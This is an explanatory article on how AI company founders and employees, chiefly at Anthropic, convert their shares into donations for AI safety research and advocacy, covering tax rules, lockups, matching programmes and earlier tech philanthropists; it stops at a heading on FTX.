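# AI lab insiders who turn equity wealth into funding for AI safety work and advocacy

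## How do shares in an AI company become money for safety work?

Companies that build the most capable AI models pay their staff partly in shares. A few of these companies have grown so valuable that fairly ordinary engineers now hold fortunes on paper. Some of those engineers believe the technology they work on could do enormous harm, and they have begun to promise and give shares to research institutes, policy groups and political campaigns that aim to reduce the danger. Some of the recipients criticise the companies the money came from. "Insiders" here means current and former founders and employees of these companies, not outside investors.

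The biggest example is Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models. It listed on the stock market in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) put its workforce at 5,300 people, many of whom will become millionaires when they sell their shares. The seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, and the company adds its own shares to what employees donate. Most of that money has not moved yet, largely for mechanical reasons.

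### From grant to gift

An engineer who joins an AI company while it is still private may get a grant of shares on top of her salary. The shares vest, meaning they become hers in instalments, typically over four years and often with none until the first anniversary. If she leaves early, she forfeits whatever has not vested.

The wealth adviser Aspiriant tells Anthropic's staff in *Planning for What Comes Next at Anthropic* (2026) that forms of equity which look similar on paper can have very different tax consequences. An option is a right to buy shares later at a price set on the day of the grant. A restricted stock unit is a promise of the share itself, and an employee owes income tax on its full value when it arrives. How much she saves by later donating such shares depends on how much they have risen since they arrived, because only that rise counts as an untaxed gain.

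Even vested shares in a private company are hard to turn into cash, because they aren't listed on an exchange and the company can usually block a sale to an outsider. Holders normally sell through a tender offer, in which the company or a group of investors buys shares from them at a set price, often with a cap on how much each person may sell.

A stock market listing gives insiders a much larger opportunity to sell their shares, though not immediately. They usually have to accept a lockup, a period in which they may not sell, so that their shares do not flood the market in the first weeks. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) gave Anthropic's terms as up to 180 days for most holders and up to 365 for the co-founders, with earlier release possible after certain quarterly results. The lockup also covers gifts, and Pollard reported that many employees can neither sell nor give away most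 of their shares until spring 2027. The value of a promised donation can change while they wait. Anthropic closed at $97.17 on its first day of trading and at $87.64 two sessions later, so an engineer's pledge of 10,000 shares to a research institute lost $95,300 in value.

When the lockup ends, she can give. The usual advice is to transfer the shares themselves and let the recipient sell them. If she asks the company to move the shares into the charity's name, the gift happens on the day the company records the transfer in its books, according to the US Internal Revenue Service's guide for donors, *Publication 526 (2025), Charitable Contributions*. She should have held the shares for more than a year by then, because her tax deduction may otherwise be smaller. In the guide's example, a donor who paid $800 for stock and gives it away five months later, when it is worth $1,000, may deduct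 only $800.

Her employer may then match her donation. With a 3-to-1 match, her 100 shares become 400 for charity. At Anthropic, the added shares are Class N shares, which carry no vote. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), they generally turn into ordinary voting shares once the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer.

### Where the shares can go

Under US law, an employee can give to several kinds of recipient, and the differences between them matter a good deal if she is thinking of funding her employer's critics.

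| Recipient | Can she deduct the gift from her taxable income? | Can she take it back? | Does the public learn her name? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public charity | Yes | No | Not unless she or the charity chooses to tell |
| Donor-advised fund | Yes, in the year she pays in | No, but she goes on advising where it ends up | Not unless she chooses to tell |
| Advocacy nonprofit (501(c)(4)) | No | No | Usually not |
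| Super PAC | No | No | Yes |
| Candidate for federal office | No | No, though the campaign may choose to refund her | Yes, once she has given more than $200 |

A public charity (a 501(c)(3) organisation, named after the section of the tax code) can do research, teach, and lobby a little, but it cannot campaign for or against candidates. Under IRS rules, a donor cannot deduct a contribution that a later event could undo, unless the chance of that is negligible. She can deduct a promissory note only as she pays it, so a pledge alone earns no deduction. She could also set up her own private foundation, but foundations have to name their large donors publicly, and Nossaman's *New IRS Rule Allows Many Nonprofits to Withhold Donor Information* confirms that public charities do not have to.

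Most insiders will first encounter the donor-advised fund, an account at a charity known as the sponsor, because Anthropic works with firms that run these funds. Once a donor pays in, the IRS explains, the sponsor has legal control and the donor keeps only the privilege of advising on investments and grants. In practice, sponsors nearly always follow the advice. The donor takes the tax deduction immediately, but the fund has no annual payout requirement, so a safety group might wait ten years for money that someone has already counted as charitable giving. The shares can never return to the donor or go to a candidate or super PAC, but they don't have to fund AI safety, and a donor who changes her mind the next year can advise the sponsor to give it all to a malaria charity.

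501(c)(4) advocacy nonprofits exist to press for policy. They may lobby freely and, according to Nonprofit Law Blog's *501(c)(4) Social Welfare Organizations*, spend up to 49% of donations on supporting a candidate. But their donors get no charitable deduction (IRS, *Donations to Section 501(c)(4) organizations*). Donors do get privacy, because under a rule change announced by the IRS (2020), these groups generally no longer report donors' names even to the IRS, although they must keep them in their own records.

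A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections so long as it does not coordinate with candidates. It must disclose its donors to the FEC, the federal election regulator. Donors commonly avoid being named by giving to an advocacy nonprofit, which then gives to the super PAC, so the filing usually shows only the nonprofit. Direct gifts to a candidate are capped at $3,500 per election, or $7,000 for a primary and a general election together, according to Inside Political Law's *FEC Raises Contribution Limits for 2025-2026* (2025).

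So an insider can give a large sum to a critic of her own company without the public knowing. Her employer might not know either, though if it matches her donation, it must at least know that she made one.

### One million dollars, given or sold first

An example helps explain why a donor might give shares instead of cash. Suppose the engineer has $1 million in shares that she has owned for more than a year and that cost her almost nothing, as can happen with a founder's shares or very early options. She also has $4 million of other income in 2026, all of it ordinary, and no other deductions to itemise. Her gain is assumed to be taxed at 23.8%, which combines the top federal rate of 20% on long-term gains with a 3.8% tax on investment income. State tax is left out for now.

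The rules on deducting charitable gifts changed at the start of 2026. *Year-End Charitable Planning* (Santoro and Hellmuth, 2025) describes a new floor, under which a donor may deduct only the part of her gifts that exceeds 0.5% of her income for the year, and a new cap, which makes each deducted dollar worth at most 35 cents to people in the top bracket, down from 37. Deductions for long-held shares given to a public charity are still limited to 30% of income, and her $1 million gift is within that limit.

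| | She gives the shares | She sells, then gives what is left |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on the gain | $0 | $238,000 |
| Charity receives | $1,000,000 | $762,000 |
| Floor (0.5% of income) | $20,000 | $25,000 |
| Amount she can deduct | $980,000 | $737,000 |
| Income tax saved at 35% | $343,000 | $257,950 |

The charity gets 31% more if she gives the shares instead of selling them and giving the after-tax cash, and she saves $85,050 more in tax. The floor on her charitable deduction is higher if she sells, because the sale adds $1 million to her income. A Californian who sold and paid an assumed further 13.3% on the gain would have $629,000 left to give.

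The tax advantage of donating shares is smaller for many employees. If an employee receives a share from a restricted stock unit when it is worth $80 and donates it at $88, her untaxed gain is $8, and the gift avoids about $1.90 in federal tax per share. Income also limits the deduction. Someone who earns $500,000 a year can deduct at most $150,000 of donated shares annually and carry the excess forward for five years, so at least $100,000 of the deductions from a $1 million gift would expire unused.

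The engineer's cost of giving depends on who receives her shares. If she sold them and kept the money, she would have $762,000 after tax. Giving them to a charity brings her $343,000 in tax relief, so the gift costs her $419,000. If she gives them to an advocacy nonprofit, she gets no deduction but owes no tax on the gain, so the gift costs her $762,000. The nonprofit takes over her original cost for tax purposes, as Adler & Colvin's *Donations of Appreciated Stock* (2017) explains, and normally owes no tax when it sells. A donor who gives shares to a political organisation, such as a super PAC, is taxed as if she had sold them, according to Arnold & Porter's *Donations of Appreciated Stock* (2016). The engineer would therefore owe $238,000 on top of losing the shares, for a total cost of $1 million. Donors who care about tax will lean towards charities, and this probably affects which kinds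 of safety work get money.

### What safety funding pays for

Much of the money pays salaries. Some recipients are technical researchers who study how to train a model to do what its makers intend, or who try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal calculations. Others test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping to build a biological weapon, which takes computing time as well as staff. Policy groups draft bills, brief legislators and answer government consultations. Campaigners buy advertisements and organise voters. The money also funds fellowships that bring newcomers into the field, and a little goes to lawyers who advise employees with something to disclose. A charity can do the research, the testing and a limited amount of lobbying, but the donor needs one of the political vehicles for election work.

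### Charity, the company line, and the critics

Talk of an AI charity boom often lumps together largely unrelated gifts. Much of the giving is ordinary charity. The organisations that told Pollard they were preparing for Anthropic money included GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, and a funder of research on wild animal welfare. An engineer who gives everything she has to GiveDirectly is doing something admirable, but she isn't taking a position on AI.

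An employee seems to risk little by funding her own employer's policy positions. Anthropic itself gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a bipartisan group that advocates AI safeguards, which Canelakes classed as "policy spending, not charity". An Anthropic employee who adds her own donation may be entirely sincere, but she is backing a position that her company already holds and funds.

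Another category is money for critics of the donor's employer, such as an outside tester whose report finds the company's safeguards weak, or a campaign to stop it training its next model. Whether a gift belongs in this category depends on the donor. A donation to Public First Action would count if it came from someone whose company opposes the safeguards the group supports. Groups also change position, and one that supports a company's favourite bill in the spring may be attacking the bill's exemptions by the autumn. The total that insiders give is therefore almost no guide to how much goes to critics.

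### The question about speech

Besides money, insiders can offer knowledge of what happens inside the companies. They can also speak out, which means criticising their own company or industry under their own names, in a staff meeting or in public. (Whistleblowing is narrower and means disclosing wrongdoing or danger.) The central question is whether funding critics substitutes for speaking out, accompanies it or makes it less likely.

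In economists' terms, giving is a substitute for speaking out if more giving leads to less speech, and a complement if it leads to more. Crowding out is broader and covers any case where one contribution causes another to shrink, whether or not the same person makes both. If the engineer pays for an outside tester and then drops a critical essay she planned to publish because she feels the tester is doing enough, her giving was a substitute and crowded out her own speech. If working with the tester gives her the facts and the confidence to publish, it was a complement. If a foundation sees her gift and cuts its own grant to the tester, that is also crowding out, even though no one is speaking out less.

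All of these are claims about cause, and testing them would require knowing what the same person would have said had she kept the money, which nobody observes. People who worry a great deal about AI are probably more likely both to give and to speak out, so a list of outspoken donors could seem to prove that giving makes people more outspoken even if it had no effect. Two related effects complicate the comparison further, because either could occur without changing an insider's own willingness to speak. An insider who still owns shares has a financial reason to want her company to prosper, whatever she gives away, and a group that depends on insiders' money may soften its criticism to keep it.

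## What have lab founders and staff promised, and how binding is it?

Press totals for Anthropic's charitable giving often combine shares from different donors. The seven co-founders have promised most of their stock. Employees can pledge part of theirs, and the company adds shares to the gift. Anthropic has also put 5% of its stock into a corporate fund, which is not insiders' money.

| | Whose shares? | Who chooses the recipients? | How firm is it? | When can shares move? |
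|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | The co-founders' own | Each co-founder | Revocable, with no legal force | Some around mid-May 2027, the rest by 18 November 2027 |
| Employee donations, with match | The employees' own, plus shares the company adds | The employee, usually as adviser to a donor-advised fund | Irrevocable once the fund has the shares | By about mid-May 2027 for most holders |
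| Public Benefit Fund | The company's | Anthropic | Shares already set aside, in an entity Anthropic owns | No timetable |

### The founders' 80%

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out the founders' pledge in a January 2026 essay on the risks of AI. According to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026), he argued that people who get rich from the technology have a responsibility to deal with its economic consequences. He was worried about "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". His concern was inequality, and the pledge is to philanthropy in general, so a founder could keep it by giving the whole 80% to cancer research.

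The amounts are large because the founders have kept a lot of their stock. Each owns between 232 million and 244 million shares, according to figures from Anthropic's S-1, the registration document for its listing, reported in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Together they hold about 1.69 billion shares, roughly 10% of the company. Eighty percent of that is 1.35 billion shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price of $83, or about $16 billion per founder.

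The founders' pledge has little legal force. Canelakes reported that Anthropic, in its S-1, calls the founders' promises "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent and leaves the timing, amounts and recipients open. Any of the seven founders could withdraw or wait decades to give. US courts do sometimes enforce a promise to a particular charity, especially if the charity has relied on it, for example by hiring staff. But the founders' pledge names no charity, so it is hard to see who could sue.

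I would be wrong to read too much into the word "revocable", though, if I were a charity planning its budget.

Lawyers write a prospectus to protect the company from shareholder lawsuits, so they would want that disclaimer even if all seven founders had already picked their charities. The disclaimer describes the founders' legal position and is poor evidence of what they plan to do.

The founders could also keep their pledge without losing control of the company, which removes a common reason for holding on to shares. The co-founders formed a company, the Founder LLC, that holds a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can appoint most of the board. Sataua reports that a co-founder keeps a place in the LLC by retaining just 2% of the ordinary voting shares held at the listing. A founder could therefore give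 away 98% of that stock and still help decide how the LLC votes.

Amodei has already given away some of his shares. Lichtenberg found that 4.6 million of the 245 million shares listed under Amodei's name are in donor-advised funds. Amodei no longer owns them but still votes them under proxy agreements. At the 23 November closing price of $87.64, they were worth about $400 million, or about 2.3% of what he has promised. The other founders may have made gifts that the ownership table does not show, because it covers only shares that a person owns or votes.

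Most of the rest must wait until the founders' lockup ends in November 2027, or slightly earlier if the company's third-quarter results trigger the release. Some shares may be unlocked in May. The founders can give cash in the meantime. According to Pollard, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November that at least one co-founder would donate within weeks to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for children that is unrelated to AI safety.

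The arrangement described in the S-1 does not cover Benjamin Mann. He has been at Anthropic since the beginning, and Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* calls him a co-founder. The same article cites his 2019 blog post on why he identified as an effective altruist, a follower of the movement that tries to do the most good per dollar. But Anthropic excludes him from its definition of "co-founders" in the S-1 and does not disclose his stake. He may well have promised as much as the others, but the $112 billion does not include any pledge from him.

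### The employee match

Anthropic's employees have a stronger financial reason to give than its founders do, because the company matches employees' gifts but not founders'. Under the plan documents filed with the S-1, staff who joined by 2024 get a 3-to-1 match on up to half of their equity, and later hires get a 1-to-1 match on up to a quarter.

Take two employees who each hold $10 million in vested shares and pledge as much as the company will match.

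| | Joined by 2024 | Joined later |
|---|---|---|
| Equity | $10 million | $10 million |
| Employee pledges | $5 million | $2.5 million |
| Company adds | $15 million | $2.5 million |
| Charity receives | $20 million | $5 million |
| Employee keeps, before tax | $5 million | $7.5 million |

The early employee gives twice as much as the later hire, and charity gets four times as much. The gap would remain wide even if the later hire also gave $5 million. The company would match only the first $2.5 million, so charity would receive $7.5 million.

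Anthropic's programme asks staff to give up a large part of their pay. About half take part, according to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). Canelakes relays TechCrunch's estimates that employees have pledged about $23 billion in stock and that the company would add roughly $53 billion, both at $95 a share.

Dividing one estimate by the other gives an average match of about 2.3 to 1. If every pledge gets either a 3-to-1 or a 1-to-1 match, about 65% of the pledged stock must come from people on the older 3-to-1 terms. If half of the 5,300 employees had pledged the $23 billion, the average pledge would be about $8.7 million. Early hires own far more stock and can pledge a larger part of it with a match, so the typical pledge is almost certainly much smaller, and much of the money probably depends on the choices of a few hundred people.

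An employee's pledge becomes irrevocable only when her shares reach the donor-advised fund. Until then, its strength depends on the terms she signed.

Weinberg reported in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the figures Anthropic showed prospective investors before the listing included a non-cash expense for the company's charitable giving. Under US accounting rules, a company generally records a donation as an expense when it makes the gift or promises it unconditionally. The charge therefore suggests that Anthropic regards at least some of this giving as done or owed, whereas the founders could cancel their pledges without changing the company's accounts.

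Anthropic pays the match in shares rather than cash, so the other shareholders bear the cost by owning a slightly smaller part of the company. They include outside investors with no interest in AI safety, who are helping to pay for whatever the employees choose to support. By TechCrunch's estimate, the match would take about 560 million shares, or a little over 3% of the total.

The employees' shorter lockup should end by the middle of May 2027, or earlier, after the company's first-quarter results. But donor-advised funds have no payout deadline, so Anthropic employees could make large, irrevocable gifts to them in May and a safety group could still have received none of the money by Christmas.

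### The company's own fund

The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, the easiest of the three to mistake for personal giving by insiders, is a commitment by the company. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to the fund, subject to shareholders' approval. The S-1 shows a contribution of 846.8 million shares, worth about $74 billion at $87.64 each. Employees and founders bear some of the cost as shareholders, but they have not personally given this money and have no individual say in where it goes.

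The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic says it chose this form over a charity so that it could switch between kinds of giving, including direct payments to groups of people. This structure keeps the shares within the corporate group, unlike stock that an employee puts into a donor-advised fund.

Outsiders therefore rely heavily on what the company decides to publish. As of October, Anthropic had not said who would oversee the fund or who would receive its money, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). Limited liability companies face fewer disclosure requirements than charitable foundations. Brian Mittendorf, who chairs the accounting department at Ohio State University, warned that payments outside conventional charity could make the public benefit harder to assess. Anthropic has promised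 a public benefit report and more detail on the fund's governance.

Anthropic's board can add another 2% of the company to the fund for every 50% rise in value above a baseline, which TechCrunch put at the $83 listing price. At that baseline, the next addition would become possible at $124.50 a share and would be worth more than $40 billion. But the board does not have to add anything, however far the share price rises.

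The fund probably won't be the main source of money for safety groups. Anthropic says in its announcement that it keeps its safety and interpretability research in-house because that work also has commercial value. One example it gives of what the fund might pay for is help for workers who lose out to AI. It has also ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, so campaigns for AI regulation would need other funding, such as the company's separate political donations.

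The corporate money known to have reached charities so far is far smaller than these totals. In November, Anthropic pledged $50 million for Bay Area nonprofits through a donor-advised fund at the San Francisco Foundation. The first $500,000 went to a food bank, a winter shelter, a firefighters' toy programme and GLIDE, a local charity. Canelakes reported that Anthropic paid for that gift separately from the Public Benefit Fund. Two larger commitments are $200 million for studying and softening AI's impact on jobs, and $150 million for Claude Corps, which sends people early in their careers to help nonprofits adopt AI. These are probably worthwhile, but none of them funds checks on whether Anthropic's models are safe.

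### What the promises are worth

TechCrunch's headline estimate of Anthropic's charitable commitments was $156 billion, at $95 a share. It includes the Public Benefit Fund, the employees' pledges and the match, but excludes the founders' commitments. Everything is in stock, so the total changes with the share price. The table below shows the amounts in billions of dollars at different share prices, with the number of shares held fixed.

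| Share price | Company fund | Employee pledges | Match | Total without founders | Founders' 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $58.90 (last private round) | 50 | 14 | 33 | 97 | 79 |
| $83.00 (listing price) | 70 | 20 | 46 | 136 | 112 |
| $87.64 (23 November close) | 74 | 21 | 49 | 144 | 118 |
| $95.00 (TechCrunch's estimate) | 80 | 23 | 53 | 156 | 128 |
| $124.50 (possible addition to the fund) | 105 | 30 | 69 | 204 | 168 |

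The fall from $95 to $87.64 over three trading sessions removed $12 billion from the total that excludes the founders. By comparison, Coefficient Giving, one of the main established funders of AI safety work, has directed a little over $8 billion to all its causes since 2014, according to Pollard. A nonprofit that bases its budget on a dollar figure in a newspaper is exposed to changes in Anthropic's stock price.

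Insiders themselves supply only $23 billion of the $156 billion, about 15%, and the company supplies the rest. With the founders' pledge included, insiders' promises total about $151 billion at $95 a share, compared with $133 billion from the company. But the founders' pledge, the least binding of these promises, makes up 85% of the insiders' total.

Anthropic says roughly 20% of its shares will go to the public good. The published figures total just under 18%. The fund is 5% of the company, the founders' pledge is about 8%, and TechCrunch's estimates for employees and the match add another 4.7%. Rounding may account for the difference, and employees may also have pledged more than TechCrunch estimated.

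The promised shares would also be hard to turn into spending. They total about 3 billion, three times as many as investors bought in the record-breaking listing. Charities could not sell that much stock quickly without pushing down the price, so they will have to sell over years or accept less. Spending the proceeds may be difficult too. Kumar Garg, whose organisation Renaissance Philanthropy matches donors with scientific projects, told Pollard that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard".

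Estimates for the whole industry are even rougher. Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, calculated in May that the valuations of leading US AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy, though donors may not give all they intend to.

### OpenAI let its staff sell before it let them give

OpenAI insiders have publicly promised far less, partly because the company for a long time did not allow employees to donate their shares. An employee who wanted to give had to wait for a tender offer, sell shares, pay tax and donate the remaining cash. In the earlier example, this route left charity with $762,000 of the engineer's $1 million.

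In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of stock to investors at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. Some of the sellers also contributed to donor-advised funds. The next month, the company opened a window in which staff could donate equity directly.

The window removed an obstacle, but a match encourages giving much more than permission does. An Anthropic employee on the older terms who donates $1 million of her own shares generates $4 million for charity, while an OpenAI employee who donates $1 million in a window of this kind generates only that $1 million. Anthropic employees' donations would therefore probably produce much more money even if the two workforces cared equally about AI safety, so the difference in dollars is not a good measure of how worried each workforce is.

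An employee who sold shares in October, unaware that she would soon be able to donate them, already owed tax that a direct gift would have avoided. Because donor-advised funds do not have to name their donors, the public cannot trace how much of the sellers' money went on to safety groups, or whether any of it reached OpenAI's critics.

OpenAI's best-known charitable commitment comes from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit tied to the company. In March 2026 the foundation said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year, EconoTimes reported. The money would go to life sciences and curing diseases, jobs and the economy, community programmes, and "AI resilience", which could include some safety work. As with Anthropic's fund, this money is not a gift from employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed the Giving Pledge in 2024, promising to give away most of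 his wealth, but he said at the time that he held no equity in OpenAI.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Donations by Google DeepMind staff are hard to track. Their shares are in Alphabet, Google's parent company, which has been publicly traded since 2004, so they do not need a tender offer or a special donation window, and no future listing will suddenly unlock their wealth. They can transfer vested shares to a charity whenever the company's trading rules allow, and nobody has to announce it. The lack of headlines about a surge in donations from DeepMind staff is therefore weak evidence about how much they give.

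Mark Zuckerberg, a founder of Meta, which now builds advanced AI, made a pledge that resembles the Anthropic founders' pledge. In December 2015, he and his wife, Priscilla Chan, said they would give away 99% of their Facebook shares during their lives. They planned to do it through the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, which they set up as a limited liability company. Facebook told investors at the time that Zuckerberg would sell or give away no more than $1 billion of stock a year for the next three years and intended to keep his majority of the votes. The pledge did not make AI safety a priority, and the initiative has concentrated on biomedical science and, especially in its earlier years, education.

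The clearest promise of AI safety funding from outside Anthropic came from Igor Babuschkin, who founded xAI with Elon Musk and others. When he left in August 2025, he announced Babuschkin Ventures, a firm that would support AI safety research and back AI start-ups. His announcement addresses safety funding more directly than anything in the Anthropic founders' pledge, but it states a purpose without committing him to a specific amount. It also combines research grants, which he would not get back, with investments that might make him richer. A company that sells safety tools to AI labs could do a lot of good, but its backer would have a commercial interest in keeping those labs as customers.

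Musk signed the Giving Pledge in 2012. According to a November 2026 Fortune article, *Elon Musk spends about an hour a week on his $16 billion foundation*, his foundation holds about $16 billion, and most of its giving in 2025 went to another Musk nonprofit. Such a transfer can count as charity for tax purposes even if no independent group receives any money.

### Do billionaires keep their pledges?

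The Giving Pledge is the obvious precedent for the Anthropic founders' promise, and neither is legally binding. Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett launched the pledge in 2010 and asked other billionaires to commit more than half of their wealth to charity, while alive or in their wills.

The Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning think tank that favours higher taxes on the rich, reviewed the Giving Pledge in *The Giving Pledge at 15* (2025). Of the 57 American individuals and couples who signed in the first year, 32 were still billionaires, and their combined wealth had nearly quadrupled before adjusting for inflation. The institute found only one living couple among them who had already given enough to meet the pledge, the former energy trader John Arnold and his wife Laura. Of 22 signers who had died, it judged that eight had met the pledge.

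The figure for living signers sounds worse than it is, since someone who dies at 95 and leaves everything to charity will have kept the promise. The figure for signers who have died is more informative, and eight out of 22 is not a good record. But that group is small, and most of its members made their fortunes in older industries.

Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, sees reasons to expect more of AI's new rich. He told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", but that the combination of "extreme peril" and promise in AI should push donors to act sooner. Adam Nash, who heads the donor-advised fund company Daffy, also expects younger donors to give faster. Daffy provides accounts to Anthropic's employees, so Nash has an interest in the prediction.

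The Anthropic founders may find their pledge easier to keep up with because they promised 80% of their shares. Each share a founder transfers counts toward the pledge, however high the price later rises. Many signers of the Giving Pledge, by contrast, gave away large sums and still fell behind because their fortunes grew faster than their donations.

Money can count as given away years before it reaches a working charity. The Institute for Policy Studies estimated that about 80% of the money donated by the original signers had gone to private foundations, which in the United States generally have to pay out only about 5% of their assets a year. Donor-advised funds have no minimum payout. All seven Anthropic founders could fully keep their pledge by transferring the promised 80% to foundations or funds like these on the day the lockup ends, and safety groups could still wait years for the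 money.

Outsiders will be able to check part of this. Since 2023, US securities rules have required directors and senior officers of listed companies to report gifts of their shares within two business days. The rule covers Dario and Daniela Amodei, who both sit on Anthropic's board, and any other co-founder who counts as a senior officer. Their reports will show how many shares they gave and when, but do not have to name the recipient. Ordinary employees do not have to file these reports.

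## What did earlier technology fortunes do for AI safety?

AI safety had rich donors long before Anthropic's staff had shares to give. People who made their money from Skype, Facebook, electric cars and cryptocurrency funded much of the field while the labs were small or did not yet exist. Most of them also invested in the labs, and two of those investors now say publicly that AI development should slow down or stop.

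The early gifts were small. Fortune (2020) described Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, as a donor to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Both were among the first organisations to treat machines cleverer than people as a serious danger. Elon Musk also funded the Oxford institute, and in January 2015 he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tallinn helped found.

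The institute used Musk's money and a smaller sum from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy to hold an open competition for research grants. Nearly 300 teams applied, and 37 shared about $7 million, an average of roughly $190,000 each. Few universities had anyone working on AI safety at the time, so a grant of that size could easily determine whether a project happened.

Musk had paid for safety research and warned the public about AI, but he still helped found OpenAI that December. In March 2023 he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and within a few months he announced a new lab, xAI.

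### Jaan Tallinn lets other people choose

Tallinn makes many of his grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has run grant rounds since 2019. The fund recruits a panel of outside "recommenders" for each round. The twelve recommenders in 2024 included the blogger Scott Alexander and Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, according to the fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). Half of the twelve stayed anonymous.

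The fund calls its method the S-process, short for "simulation process". Each recommender draws a curve for every applicant, showing how much good she thinks the next dollar would do as the applicant's funding rises. Suppose she has $300,000 to divide between a group that tests AI models and a group that campaigns for regulation. She scores the testers' first dollar at 10 and the campaigners' first dollar at 6, and each group's score falls by one point for every $50,000 it receives. The testers get the first $200,000, because until then their next dollar scores higher. The next dollar then scores 6 for both groups, so they split the remaining $100,000 equally, and the testers end up with $250,000 and the campaigners with $50,000.

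Tallinn also draws curves, which show how much he values letting each recommender allocate another dollar. Software uses both sets of curves to simulate many ways of dividing the money, while the recommenders argue and revise their scores. Tallinn can then adjust the final amounts.

Tallinn keeps a good deal of control. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* divides the 2025 recommenders into a main panel of six, a "freedom" panel of three and a "fairness" panel of three. The fund had expected the two smaller panels to allocate between $2 million and $4 million each, but the freedom panel ended up with $13.99 million and the fairness panel with $1.8 million. A gap that wide probably reflects Tallinn's view of whose judgement to trust.

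The field is small, and applicants sometimes sit on the panels. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who run MIRI, were both on the main panel in 2025, when MIRI received a recommendation of $1,607,000. All but $46,000 of that came from the freedom panel, where neither of them sat, which eases the concern about a conflict of interest. The 2024 panels had recommended just $54,000 for MIRI, and such a large change from one year to the next makes budgeting difficult.

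The totals have grown unevenly. The table adds up the rounds listed in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* and the 2025 results.

| Year | Total across announced rounds |
|---|---|
| 2019 | $2.0 million |
| 2020 | $5.4 million |
| 2021 | $19.4 million |
| 2022 | $18.1 million |
| 2023 | $42.3 million |
| 2024 | $24.0 million |
| 2025 | $34.9 million |

That comes to about $146 million over seven years, some of it from funders other than Tallinn. The 2023 figure also includes $9.6 million in grants organised by a separate programme, Lightspeed Grants. About $29 million of the 2025 money was for AI work. For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million, with Tallinn again as the funder and new rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement.

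About $9.7 million of the 2025 total is in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if a group first raises money from other donors. This rewards charities for broadening their support, nearly the reverse of Anthropic's match, which makes a charity's income depend more heavily on one company. Tallinn also had a practical reason, since he described the fund's money as "ridiculously contested" in *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2025).

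Tallinn also made an unusually precise commitment for 2020 to 2024 in *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge*. For 2024, he owed 20,000 times the year's lowest price of ether, the Ethereum network's cryptocurrency. The low was $2,100, so he owed $42 million. He reported $51 million in grants, 21% more than he had promised, plus $2 million for administration and software.

Charities could check each year whether Tallinn had kept his promise, which nobody can do with the Anthropic founders' pledge. Because he based the amount on ether's lowest price of the year, they also had a cautious number to plan around. If the price doubled in the summer and halved by Christmas, his commitment stayed the same.

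### The Facebook fortune

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna set up the foundation Good Ventures in 2011 to give away his fortune. Open Philanthropy developed alongside it to research where the money should go. Within a few years it was funding AI safety, with grants much larger than the Future of Life Institute's earlier ones. In 2016 it gave about $5.6 million to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and in 2019 it gave $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute at Georgetown University. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, when it began to present itself more openly as an adviser to other donors.

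Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, counts $336 million for AI safety out of more than $4 billion in grants this funder has made since 2014, or about 8%. Pollard's more recent figure for all causes is twice the site's, so the AI safety total is probably out of date and too low. Despite that small share, the site estimates that the funder supplied around 60% of the AI safety money from outside the labs.

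When one organisation supplies 60% of a field's money, a researcher whose idea doesn't appeal to its staff has few other places to go, and she may never find out whether the idea was bad or merely unfashionable. In October 2025 the funder, Coefficient Giving, conceded that it held "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and asked other donors to correct its blind spots, according to Transformer, whose own main funder is Coefficient Giving.

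AI safety funding became concentrated with Moskovitz and Tuna largely because other rich people weren't interested. In 2015 there were hardly any other funders for them to displace. Two cryptocurrency fortunes briefly looked like serious rival sources of money.

### Vitalik Buterin's joke coins

In 2021 the creators of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu sent a huge amount of it, unsolicited, to Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, who gave much of it away. The Future of Life Institute sold its share for about $665 million, more than sixty times what Musk had given the institute six years earlier.

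The institute used some of the money for a $25 million grant programme and for doctoral fellowships in Buterin's name. It has also campaigned hard, publishing the 2023 letter that Musk signed and organising a 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence. Because the gift arrived all at once and without conditions, the institute does not have to ask Buterin for more each year.

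### FTX and the promises it broke

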